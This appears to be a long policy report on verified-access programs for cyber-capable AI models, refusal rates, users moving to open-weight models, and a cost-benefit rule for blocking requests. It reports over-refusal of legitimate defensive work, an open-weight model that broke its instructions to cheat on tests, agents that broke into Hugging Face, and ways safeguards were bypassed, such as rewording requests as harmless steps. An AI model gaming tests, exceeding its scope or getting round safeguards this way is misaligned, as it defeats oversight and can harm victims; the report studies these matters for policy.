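| Another company's product | Defense and Red Team | Get an enrollment link from its maker |

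By default, the program requires human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support. Only customers with an exemption from retention can therefore enroll through Bedrock. Customers without one have to wait or use another route, even if they would accept human review.

On Google's own service, members have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use, which gives Anthropic text that Google would otherwise hold. Defense Access has a two-day target, but someone who needs Mythos on any of the cloud platforms waits closer to a week, because access to that model starts about five business days after approval.

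### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to prove they work in security, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces some general models' refusals of defensive work, including incident response. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security research and is meant for penetration testing and exploit development.

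OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a rare measurement of the effect of approval. OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests for tasks such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login, and counted how many each model completed.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
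| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the separate system that screens requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the completion rate hardly moved because the model's own training still caused it to refuse. OpenAI had to train a different model to change that behavior. A program that only switches off classifiers may therefore do little for users whose requests the model itself refuses.

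The test contains the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so it doesn't show that Blue is useless. A fairer test of Blue would use malware analysis and incident records, but OpenAI gives no figure for those. The 95 percent figure is good news only if the people making the requests are who they say they are.

#### Blue and the newest models

OpenAI says that as of the end of November, Blue approval reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but customers needed Red to relax the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A Blue user therefore has to choose between the newest model and the looser limits. Anthropic's Defense Access, by contrast, includes Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

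Red doesn't unlock everything either. GPT-6 Cyber, the specialized model OpenAI released on November 5, needs a separate approval.

#### Checks and settings

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be 18 or over and have a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager. It gave existing members until October 1 to comply.

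These rules make accounts harder to steal, but they can lock out the owner. According to OpenAI, a member who loses all her keys can start recovery with a saved code, but then has to wait 48 hours. If that happens during an attack, she will probably need a colleague's account.

Organizations complete business verification with an outside company, Persona, and OpenAI then makes its own checks. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* also requires single sign-on for Red, so that each company controls its employees' logins in one place. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from a network address the customer has registered. This would prevent a thief from using a stolen key on their own computer, but not on a machine they had broken into inside the company.

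Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator has to enable it for particular users or API projects, and people using Codex, OpenAI's coding app, then have to turn it on themselves. These steps keep the less restricted model away from work that doesn't need it. However, a responder in a hurry could get one of the several settings wrong, and a change to an API project can take 15 minutes to apply.

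#### Client work and Amazon Bedrock

Ordinary members can't use Daybreak for customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate route for security firms. The partners include large consultancies such as Accenture and security companies such as CrowdStrike. They can build the models into their products and services, but they can't give clients direct access to them.

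In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI also commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services. The subsidy could help a water company that can't afford the models, but the company would still have to pass the identity check.

Both tiers have been available on Amazon Bedrock since August, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), and customers there still need OpenAI's approval. The models OpenAI lists for Bedrock, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, are older than those on its own platform.

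### The two programs side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Newest models in that tier | Included | Standard safeguards |
| Login rule for individuals | Multi-factor, phishing-resistant from December 15 | Physical security key |
| Limit on approved users | 75 or 25 in the higher tiers | None given |
| Logging | Required, with exemptions | Zero data retention needs separate approval |
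| Client work | Separate approval for each service or product | Partner program |
| Amazon Bedrock | Only with a retention exemption, for now | Both tiers |
| Target review time | Two days or two weeks | None given |

Anthropic's program offers independent researchers more capable models than OpenAI's does. OpenAI's program requires them to have stronger account protection, until Anthropic tightens its rules in mid-December. A company that does its security work through Bedrock will probably find OpenAI's program easier to join. Neither program suits a penetration tester who works alone, since both limit individuals to the tier for defensive work.

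### Know-your-customer rules

The programs resemble the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank checks a customer's identity when it opens an account, learns what activity is normal for them, and looks more closely at risky customers. The law requires banks to do this, and regulators can inspect how well they do it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI set their own standards.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar duty for cloud companies. American companies that rent out computing power would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained powerful AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when the administration changed in January 2025. The proposal covered services on which customers run their own software, so it might not have applied to a company that only runs its own model on customers'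 prompts. It also would not have required companies to check whether customers had permission to test a particular system.

Without an outside standard, a rejected applicant has little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. The company found an error in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. It apologized, but didn't say how many people lost access or whether the error had let in anyone who should have failed.

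### Where verification falls short

An identity check can establish that an applicant is a real person with a real job, but not what she will do next month. A certified tester might attack a former employer, or test a server that she wrongly believes her client owns. Anthropic requires that someone approve each test in advance, which addresses the second problem, but it asks the organization to confirm this and doesn't describe checking each approval itself.

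Verifying the user also does not make the model reliable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working for OpenAI's own researchers, whose identities were known. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and it encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

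Attackers can also get access without applying. Axios reports that some of the people in Talos' records appeared to be using compromised business accounts and API tokens. The login rules should make this harder, but an intruder who controls an employee's computer may be able to use her session after she logs in.

#### Who can't get through the door

Some honest people can obtain the documents used for verification more easily than others. Anthropic gives three examples of accreditations for testing firms, and two of them, CHECK and FedRAMP, belong to British and American government schemes, so a good tester in Kenya may have neither. Anyone can earn credit for discovering a new vulnerability, but doing so takes time. Small firms have another option, but it requires a year of business registration and two certified staff.

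Some applicants may fail because of where they are or whom they serve. In an October version of its program page, Anthropic said it considers an organization's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. This caution is reasonable, since a government could order a local security firm to share its account, but it leaves honest defenders in those countries with only ordinary access.

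#### Too many blocks, or too few

Approved users still run into blocks. Anthropic warns members to expect some refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete about 43 percent of the advanced requests, even though only specially approved customers could use it. Security researchers had complained of persistent refusals with that model, and OpenAI trained its successor partly in response. The complaints extend beyond verified users, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

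Helton (2026) reported the opposite error in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, which found that approval under Anthropic's earlier, single-level program loosened more than the company had stated. A developer needs to test both what verified accounts can do and what they can't.

### What to track

The developer should calculate the approval rate separately for each type of applicant. Suppose a program approves 95 percent of 900 large companies and 40 percent of 100 small firms. Its overall rate is 89.5 percent, even though it turns down most small firms. The developer should also count people who hit a block and saw the invitation to apply but never did, because a long list of required documents may put them off, and the approval rate doesn't include them.

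Review times need the same breakdown and should include applications that are still waiting. Anthropic's two days and two weeks are targets. Its program page doesn't give actual review times, even though it says Red Team reviews are running late.

The developer should record the cause of each block that occurs after a user is approved, because each cause has a different remedy. An administrator can fix a missing setting in minutes, but a user whose request falls outside her tier needs a new application. The developer should also count classifier blocks and model refusals separately. If all four causes are combined, the developer could mistake blocks caused by a confusing settings page for a safety problem.

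The most direct test of whether verification works is to compare abuse per account between verified and unverified accounts. The comparison can mislead because verified users' traffic is usually logged, which means the developer will find more of their abuse. A company with 75 approved users also has more chances to misuse the model than one person does, so the developer should count people as well as organizations.

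A developer may also have too few verified users to show that they are safer than unverified ones. If it finds no abuse among 2,000 verified users, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, at 95 percent confidence. If the developer knows that 1 in 1,000 unverified users is abusive, this result doesn't establish that verified users are safer. With 20,000 verified users and no abuse, the upper limit would drop to about 1 in 6,700, which would be convincing if the search for abuse was thorough.

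A lower rate may not be enough, either, because a verified user can do more damage with a less restricted model:

expected harm per user = chance of abuse × harm if it happens

If looser limits make each case of abuse ten times as harmful, verification has to cut the chance of abuse by more than 90 percent for a verified user to pose less risk than an unverified one. The developer might still accept a somewhat higher risk if the looser limits help defenders prevent attacks, but it would need to estimate both the added risk and the harm prevented.

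Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives approval rates, actual review times, blocks per approved user or abuse per verified account in its program documentation. OpenAI's completion rates come closest, but they measure how models answer OpenAI's own test rather than what happens to its customers. Approval rates and review times would be the easiest to publish, since publishing them would not help an attacker gain access.

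## Where users go after a denial

A user who fails a verification check, or never applies, usually still has a task to finish. They may reword the request, do the work by hand, or find another model that can be used for it. The harm a denial prevents and the trouble it causes depend largely on what that other model can do.

### Three destinations

A denied user's quickest option is another developer's hosted model. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes a lab exercise at ExtraHop, which sells software for detecting attacks. Its engineers asked AI agents to investigate attacks on a Windows flaw, and many models refused when the request named the flaw. Most completed the work once the engineers described it as odd network behavior and broke it into steps, but one major model refused every version. Because models refuse different requests,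 a user blocked by one provider has a fair chance with another.

A user can also buy the same model from another seller. This often helps them less because the developer's classifiers may come with the model, as Anthropic's do on Bedrock. But the new seller keeps separate records and may not know about an earlier ban.

Third, users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did for its investigation in July. People without suitable hardware can rent it. According to Bianco, companies such as Baseten and Together AI will run a model the customer chooses without adding refusals, though dedicated capacity is often scarce.

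| Destination | Safeguards the user meets | Who can still see the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's hosted model | The other developer's | The other developer or its cloud platform |
| The same model from another seller | Mostly the same ones | The new seller, if it keeps logs |
| An open-weight model on the user's machines | Only what the developer trained into the model, which the user can remove | The user |

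### Legitimate users and displaced attackers

Suppose a provider blocks 5,000 people who ask a dual-use question, and one in 500 is an attacker. If 40 percent of each group goes elsewhere, the provider loses 1,996 legitimate users and displaces four attackers. Almost everyone counted in a report that "2,000 users left after a block" would be a legitimate user.

The two groups may also behave differently. Bianco writes that state-sponsored attackers moved to self-hosted models after developers banned them, but he doesn't name them. An attacker who only wants a working exploit doesn't care which model wrote it. The companies that copied Claude had less reason to switch because they wanted Claude's own answers, and they came back through other accounts.

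### The marginal effect of a denial

The marginal effect of a denial is the difference it makes to what happens in the end:

harm prevented = harm if the provider answers − harm if the user turns to the next-best option

In a hypothetical case, 100 attackers would each cause $10,000 of damage with a hosted model, and the provider blocks them all. Thirty give up, and the other 70 switch to a weaker model and cause 80 percent as much damage each. Total damage falls from $1 million to $560,000, so the denials prevented 44 percent of it. If all 100 had switched to an equally good model at a similar cost, the denials would have prevented nothing, even though each denial was correct under the provider's policy.

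Usage fees are unlikely to deter attackers from switching models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the cost of a long simulated attack at developers' advertised prices. The attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The main burdens of switching are setup time and failed attempts.

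False denials also do little harm to a defender who has a good substitute ready. Bianco points out that Hugging Face could switch models during an incident because hosting open models is its business. Most security teams can't do that, so a false denial does them much more harm.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry and Jaeho Lee for the research group Epoch AI, compared open and closed models in October 2026. It used the Cyber ECI, which combines results from many cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the main scores in *The Epoch Brief*.

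| Model | Released | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | By October | 171 |

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scores between the closed models released in March and April, which were six to seven months old in October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

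*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures general ability using an index from Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have had private models at those levels earlier, so the lag behind the laboratories is probably longer.

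These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch's figure of six to seven months is the lag as of October. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, it was only four or five months behind the closed models with similar scores.

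#### Why the average can mislead

Providers decide whether to block particular tasks, and how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can vary widely by task. Suppose open-weight models are level with closed ones on five dangerous tasks and a year behind on another five. The average lag is six months, but users blocked from the first five tasks can get equally capable help from an open-weight model.

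AISI found a difference of this kind in GLM-5.2. On 70 short exercises, the model matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short exercises. The simulations also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

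Results from other tests of GLM-5.2 differ more widely. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found the model about level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both findings could be right because the tests covered different work.

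For some attacks, the lag behind closed models has already stopped mattering, because an attacker with a working exploit doesn't need a better model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks that could steal files and saved passwords from anyone who opened a malicious web page. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, though closed models may well be better at this.

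Test scores can also make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete multistage attacks, but that in separate tests the model broke its instructions to reach some of its answers. Cheating makes a score a less reliable measure of skill, though a real attacker could still use any shortcut that worked.

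Fallbacks can make the closed models look too weak. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 with its fallbacks, so a weaker model answered some of the questions. That score reflects fairly well what an ordinary customer gets, but it understates what a verified user with fewer blocked requests could do. For a user whose request falls back, the useful comparison is between the open-weight model and the fallback model.

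### Who has moved, and why

Security companies have started to prepare for refusals. TechTarget reports that the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 security vendors founded in July, has proposed a design that lets customers switch AI models when a request fails. TechTarget also identifies the models that blocked Hugging Face's analysis as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, which Hugging Face had not initially named.

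Bianco advises security teams to keep their own fallback. In his setup, a gateway detects refusals from a hosted model and sends the refused prompts to a smaller model that the team controls. The team has to maintain two systems, and the second model may interpret a prompt differently from the first. He also suggests that companies in one industry could pay for a shared model, though they would all need it at once if an attack hit the whole industry.

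In the Ukrainian news report *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (InternetUA, 2026), Chris Thompson, who heads the security company RemoteThreat, said that American restrictions push law-abiding researchers toward Chinese open-weight models. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense said that his colleagues use hosted models mainly for reverse engineering and do their vulnerability research and exploit development locally. The reason he gave was confidentiality, because an unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars and Crowdfense doesn't want the details to leave its own systems. Working locally may therefore not be a response to refusals, even though hosted models tend to block exploit development.

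The best-documented moves outside security have even less to do with refusals. In November, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They attributed the trend to cost, customization and performance close to that of the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Most of that work is unlikely to trigger cybersecurity or biology classifiers.

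IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company pays the developers for these models, so an analyst who tracked spending would miss nearly all of this use.

Users can also have several reasons at once for using another model. Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40 percent of the vulnerabilities in its tests, according to TechTarget, so a security company would want several models even if none refused its requests. Price matters most for work that any good model can do. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model scores three points below the leading closed model on one index and costs 60 percent as much.

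| Main reason for moving | What the provider would probably see |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Blocked kinds of work stop soon after a denial, while other work continues |
| Price | High-volume, routine work leaves, often after a price change or a cheaper release |
| Privacy | Sensitive work leaves or never arrives, whether or not the provider blocks it |
| Control | Whole applications leave, often after the provider changes or withdraws a model |

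None of these patterns proves the reason. Crowdfense's traffic would fit the first row, although its explanation belongs in the third.

### How a provider could measure substitution

A provider can start by checking whether the users it denied send fewer requests of the same kind afterwards. Because some would have left anyway, it should compare them with users whose requests scored just below the blocking threshold, who were doing nearly the same work but got an answer. People who never ask about security are a poor comparison because they differ from the denied users in too many ways.

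Suppose 2,000 users scored just above the threshold for a block and 2,000 just below it. Over the next month, 24 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second stop sending security work. The block then appears to have caused 9 percent of the users it affected to stop, give or take about 2.4 points for chance. The provider should count departures by type of work, because a company that moves only its malware analysis elsewhere will still look like an active customer.

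The method reveals very little about attackers because, if one user in 500 were an attacker, each group of 2,000 would contain only about four. It also doesn't show whether the missing users went elsewhere or, if they did, where.

Providers can use an exit survey to ask denied users what they use now, for which tasks, and whether they would have left without the block. Companies such as Crowdfense might give useful answers, since their reason is respectable. Attackers will lie or ignore the survey, and customers who left in anger may not reply, so the answers will probably describe the mildest cases best.

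To follow attackers, providers would have to compare records. One could share a scrambled identifier for a banned actor's payment card or email address, and the others could report whether it appears among their own accounts. The Frontier Model Forum already exists for this kind of cooperation. Its publication *The AI security landscape* lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If 30 of 100 banned actors turn up at another member, at least 30 percent have moved. The other 70 may have stopped, changed their details or gone to a provider outside the group. Sharing could also cause a wrongly banned customer to lose access to several services, so a match should start a review rather than a ban.

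Providers' records don't cover models on private machines. Researchers have found some of these models from outside. MEXC's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (2026) describes a study of thousands of open-source models running beyond the major platforms' safeguards. Such searches mostly find computers that their owners have left reachable from the internet. After a break-in, investigators can sometimes recover the attacker's tools and see which model the attacker used.

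#### Changing the rules in stages

The strongest causal evidence would come from a policy change that reaches different customers at different times. With a change like Anthropic's narrower biology classifier from August, a provider could switch a new, randomly chosen quarter of its customers each week and see whether biology work increases in each group soon after its switch. If a competitor cut its prices in week two, that would affect all four groups at once, so the differences between them would still measure the classifier's effect.

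Rolling out a stricter rule in stages is harder, because attackers may move into the group that doesn't have it yet. Suppose each group starts with 100 abusive requests a week, and 30 of them move from the strict group to the other. A provider that compares the resulting 70 and 130 might conclude that the rule cuts abuse by 46 percent, when the total is still 200. Counting abuse across both groups would reveal the error.

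### What a fall in observed abuse can mean

Suppose a provider tightens its classifier and the number of abusive requests it finds each month drops from 1,000 to 400. Some attackers may have given up (deterrence), and others may have taken the same work to another model (displacement). The provider may also be missing abuse that continues on its own service.

The last possibility follows from simple arithmetic:

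abuse found = abuse that happened × share the provider detects

If a provider receives 2,000 abusive requests each month and detects half of them, it finds 1,000. Detection might fall to 20 percent if attackers learn to split their work into innocent-looking steps, or if more customers stop allowing data retention. The provider would then find 400, even though the number of abusive requests had not changed.

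A provider can check whether it has lost visibility by planting test requests from accounts that its reviewers don't know about. If the reviewers catch as many as before, lost visibility is less likely. Displacement should then show up as misuse at other providers or attacks on victims, while deterrence should reduce both. But attacks rise and fall for many reasons, so a single provider's policy may have no visible effect on them even if it works.

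### Does a determined user make strict denials pointless?

This evidence may mean that strict denials no longer achieve much. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap and that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance no longer believed anyone could keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious users. The safeguards on open-weight models are certainly weak. The nonprofit SaferAI reports in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64 to 100 percent of attempts.

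On this view, strict denials could even make matters worse by pushing attackers from hosted models, where they leave records and can lose their accounts, to models on their own computers, where nobody can monitor or ban them. Defenders also lose time to refusals or switch tools.

Delay may still have value even if every capability eventually becomes public. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company's restricted release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. An open-weight model with similar exploit-building abilities came out about five months later. Anthropic has an interest in defending restricted access, but AISI also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

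How much the delay helps depends on how many fixes users install before it ends. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders get it six months before attackers do. If users have installed fixes for 700 by then, attackers can still exploit 300. If defenders have found all 1,000 but users have installed only 100 fixes, attackers can still exploit 900. The Firefox experiment suggests that the second case can be worse than it looks, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw.

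Added effort may also stop some people permanently. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, worries that AI lets people do harm without the years of training that usually also teach professional ethics. Someone without that training may give up if a chat app refuses and the alternative is to set up a server. But this obstacle is shrinking, because hosting companies will run an open-weight model for anyone with a payment card.

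The first reading fits capabilities that open-weight models already provide cheaply, such as turning a published browser fix into an exploit. Blocking these on a hosted model will stop some careless or unskilled attackers but seriously hinder defenders. The second fits capabilities that only the newest closed models have. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on December 2 that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. If open-weight models take another four to seven months to match that, strict limits could give defenders until spring or summer 2027.

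Biology is harder to judge because most of the careful measurements concern cybersecurity, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. A short delay might matter more in biology, since a single successful attack could kill a great many people. In either field, a block may no longer be justified once someone releases a better open-weight model, so the provider has to keep testing what users could get elsewhere, as Anthropic did before it brought back Fable 5.

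## Combining the measures into an access decision

A provider may know how much abuse it receives, how much its classifier stops and what users can get elsewhere, and still not know whether to block. It has to weigh the harm that blocking prevents against the legitimate work that blocking interrupts. A simple rule with six inputs makes the comparison explicit:

- p is the share of requests that are harmful
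- r is the share of harmful requests that the provider blocks
- m is the share of blocked abuse that succeeds elsewhere
- f is the false-denial rate
- H is the harm done by one abusive request
- D is the cost of one false denial

Blocking pays when

p × r × (1 − m) × H > (1 − p) × f × D

The left side is the average harm prevented per request, and the right side is the average cost to legitimate users.

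Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1 percent, r is 90 percent, m is 50 percent and f is 2 percent. Out of a million requests, the provider blocks 900 abusive ones, but half of those attempts succeed elsewhere, so it prevents 450. It also denies 19,980 legitimate requests. Blocking prevents more harm than it causes only if an abusive request does at least 44 times as much harm as a false denial.

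If the provider exempts verified users from the block and f drops to 0.5 percent, the ratio falls to about 11. So if abuse is 30 times as harmful as a false denial, blocking only unverified users is worthwhile, even though blocking everyone is not. A few attackers will pass the check, but even if that lowers r to 80 percent, the ratio rises only to 12.5.

Better classifiers are a less certain way to reduce f. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity, using harmless requests matched with harmful ones on the same topic. The main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests, and even the reference versions blocked 9 to 18 of the 70. The paper suggests that a policy can directly use authenticated evidence, such as proof of a user's role or ownership of a system.

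A provider that already blocks some requests should apply the rule to the change it is considering. The stricter threshold in the earlier example stopped 50 more harmful requests and 29,970 more legitimate ones. If half of those 50 succeed elsewhere, the change is worthwhile only when H is at least about 1,200 times D. Averaging over all the blocks would give a ratio of only about 105, which could make a bad change look acceptable.

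### What each measure contributes

| Measure | Input | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Logging coverage | p | How much abuse it could have found |
| Account evasion | m | How much blocked abuse succeeds through another account |
| Abuse concentration | p and H | Which groups cause the harm, and whether bans could replace blocks |
| Denial accuracy | r and f | How much abuse and legitimate work the classifier stops |
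| Incident-response refusal rate | f and D | How often denials reach people under attack |
| Substitution | m | How much blocked abuse succeeds with another model |

Abuse concentration helps show where harm comes from, but estimating H also requires a model of how a request could lead to damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends building this model from representative scenarios and separating the harm that AI adds from the harm that would happen without it. The provider should count only the added harm in H, and should not subtract the same substitute twice, once from H and again through m.

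Poor logging can leave p uncertain enough to change the decision. Suppose a provider can search 60 percent of its traffic and finds that 0.1 percent of that traffic is harmful. If the harmful share of the other 40 percent is a tenth as high, the overall share is 0.064 percent and the break-even ratio is 69. If it is ten times as high, the overall share is 0.46 percent and the ratio is about 10. A provider that believes H is 30 times D would choose differently in the two cases, but it can't determine which case it is in by studying the logged traffic.

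D varies even more, because a false denial during a live attack can do far more harm than one in ordinary work. If 1 percent of false denials affect someone fighting an intruder, and each of those does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the average false denial is 11 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Abuse would then have to be about 490 times as harmful as an ordinary false denial before blocking prevented more harm than it caused. Giving responders a separate route to access removes most of the harm from false denials without loosening the rules for everybody else.

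### Where the rule can go wrong

Averages are unreliable when a very rare event could be catastrophic. Suppose a false denial costs $200, so blocking is worthwhile if the average abusive request causes more than about $8,900 of damage. Nearly all abusive requests cause $1,000 of damage, but one in a million causes $10 billion. That raises the average to about $11,000, so blocking is worthwhile. If the true chance is one in ten million, the average is about $2,000 and blocking isn't worthwhile. If one request in a thousand is abusive, a one-in-a-million catastrophe would happen about once in a billion requests, so a provider can't wait to learn the true chance from its own records.

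The rule also adds together the harms to attack victims, who may never have used the model, and to customers who are wrongly denied access. The provider bears neither harm in full, and may be tempted to value a false denial at the price of a lost subscription even when the denial keeps a hospital offline for another day. The average rate of false denials can also be low while one profession receives nearly all of them. A provider could add a limit to the rule, for example that no group of legitimate users may have more than 5 percent of its requests denied without an alternative route.

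Abusers adapt once a policy is in place. If they learn to get half of the previously blocked requests through, r drops from 90 to 45 percent and the break-even ratio doubles to 89. A better open-weight model also increases the ratio, by raising m. If m rises to 90 percent with the other inputs unchanged, the ratio is 222. A calculation that justified a block may therefore be wrong a few months later.

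### Blocking first or banning afterwards

The argument for caution is that a provider can later loosen a classifier that blocks too much, but it can't take back an answer that has already helped someone build a weapon. Fable 5's provider followed this reasoning when it blocked almost all biology requests at launch and then narrowed the classifier in August. As a result, people with everyday health questions had to wait until August for Fable's help, and professional biology research remained blocked even then. But these users could get answers from a weaker model in the meantime, while the damage from a biological attack might have no limit.

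The opposing argument is that blocking would certainly burden thousands of people, while much of the harm is speculative. A provider could instead answer requests, keep good records and ban people whose later behavior shows harmful intent. This would also give the provider more evidence, because a sequence of requests is easier to judge than the first one. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, that people will eventually find software flaws with or without AI. He would rather the government concentrated on making systems harder to attack.

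Banning users after they abuse a service works only if the provider can detect the abuse before the damage is done and can keep those users out. These conditions hold reasonably well for scams and mass-produced spam, but not for a break-in that takes three hours or a request sent with a stolen key.

The better choice therefore depends on the kind of request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates both the offensive risk and the defensive benefit of a request, and criticizes earlier frameworks for leaving out the benefit. Its most restrictive example policy answers only low-risk requests with at least a moderate benefit. This policy would be a sensible starting point for requests that could contribute to mass casualties, but much too strict for a request to explain a suspicious log.

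### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The Fable 5 case shows how hard it is to decide on access when the parties don't share their evidence. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. The company said outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said only that the government had not objected.

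Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

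The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. In Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, White House adviser David Sacks says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic says the company got 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

#### What each party knew

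| Party | Evidence it cited | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A report demonstrating the bypass | A test on previously unknown flaws in real software |
| US government | Its own tests, and the risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Published results, and a public standard for restoring access |
| Anthropic | Red-team results, and a comparison with weaker models | A missed-abuse rate for real traffic, and a count of accounts that had used the bypass |

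Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, pointed out the gap in Amazon's evidence after reading the report, which Anthropic had shared with her. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that the researchers had used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves.

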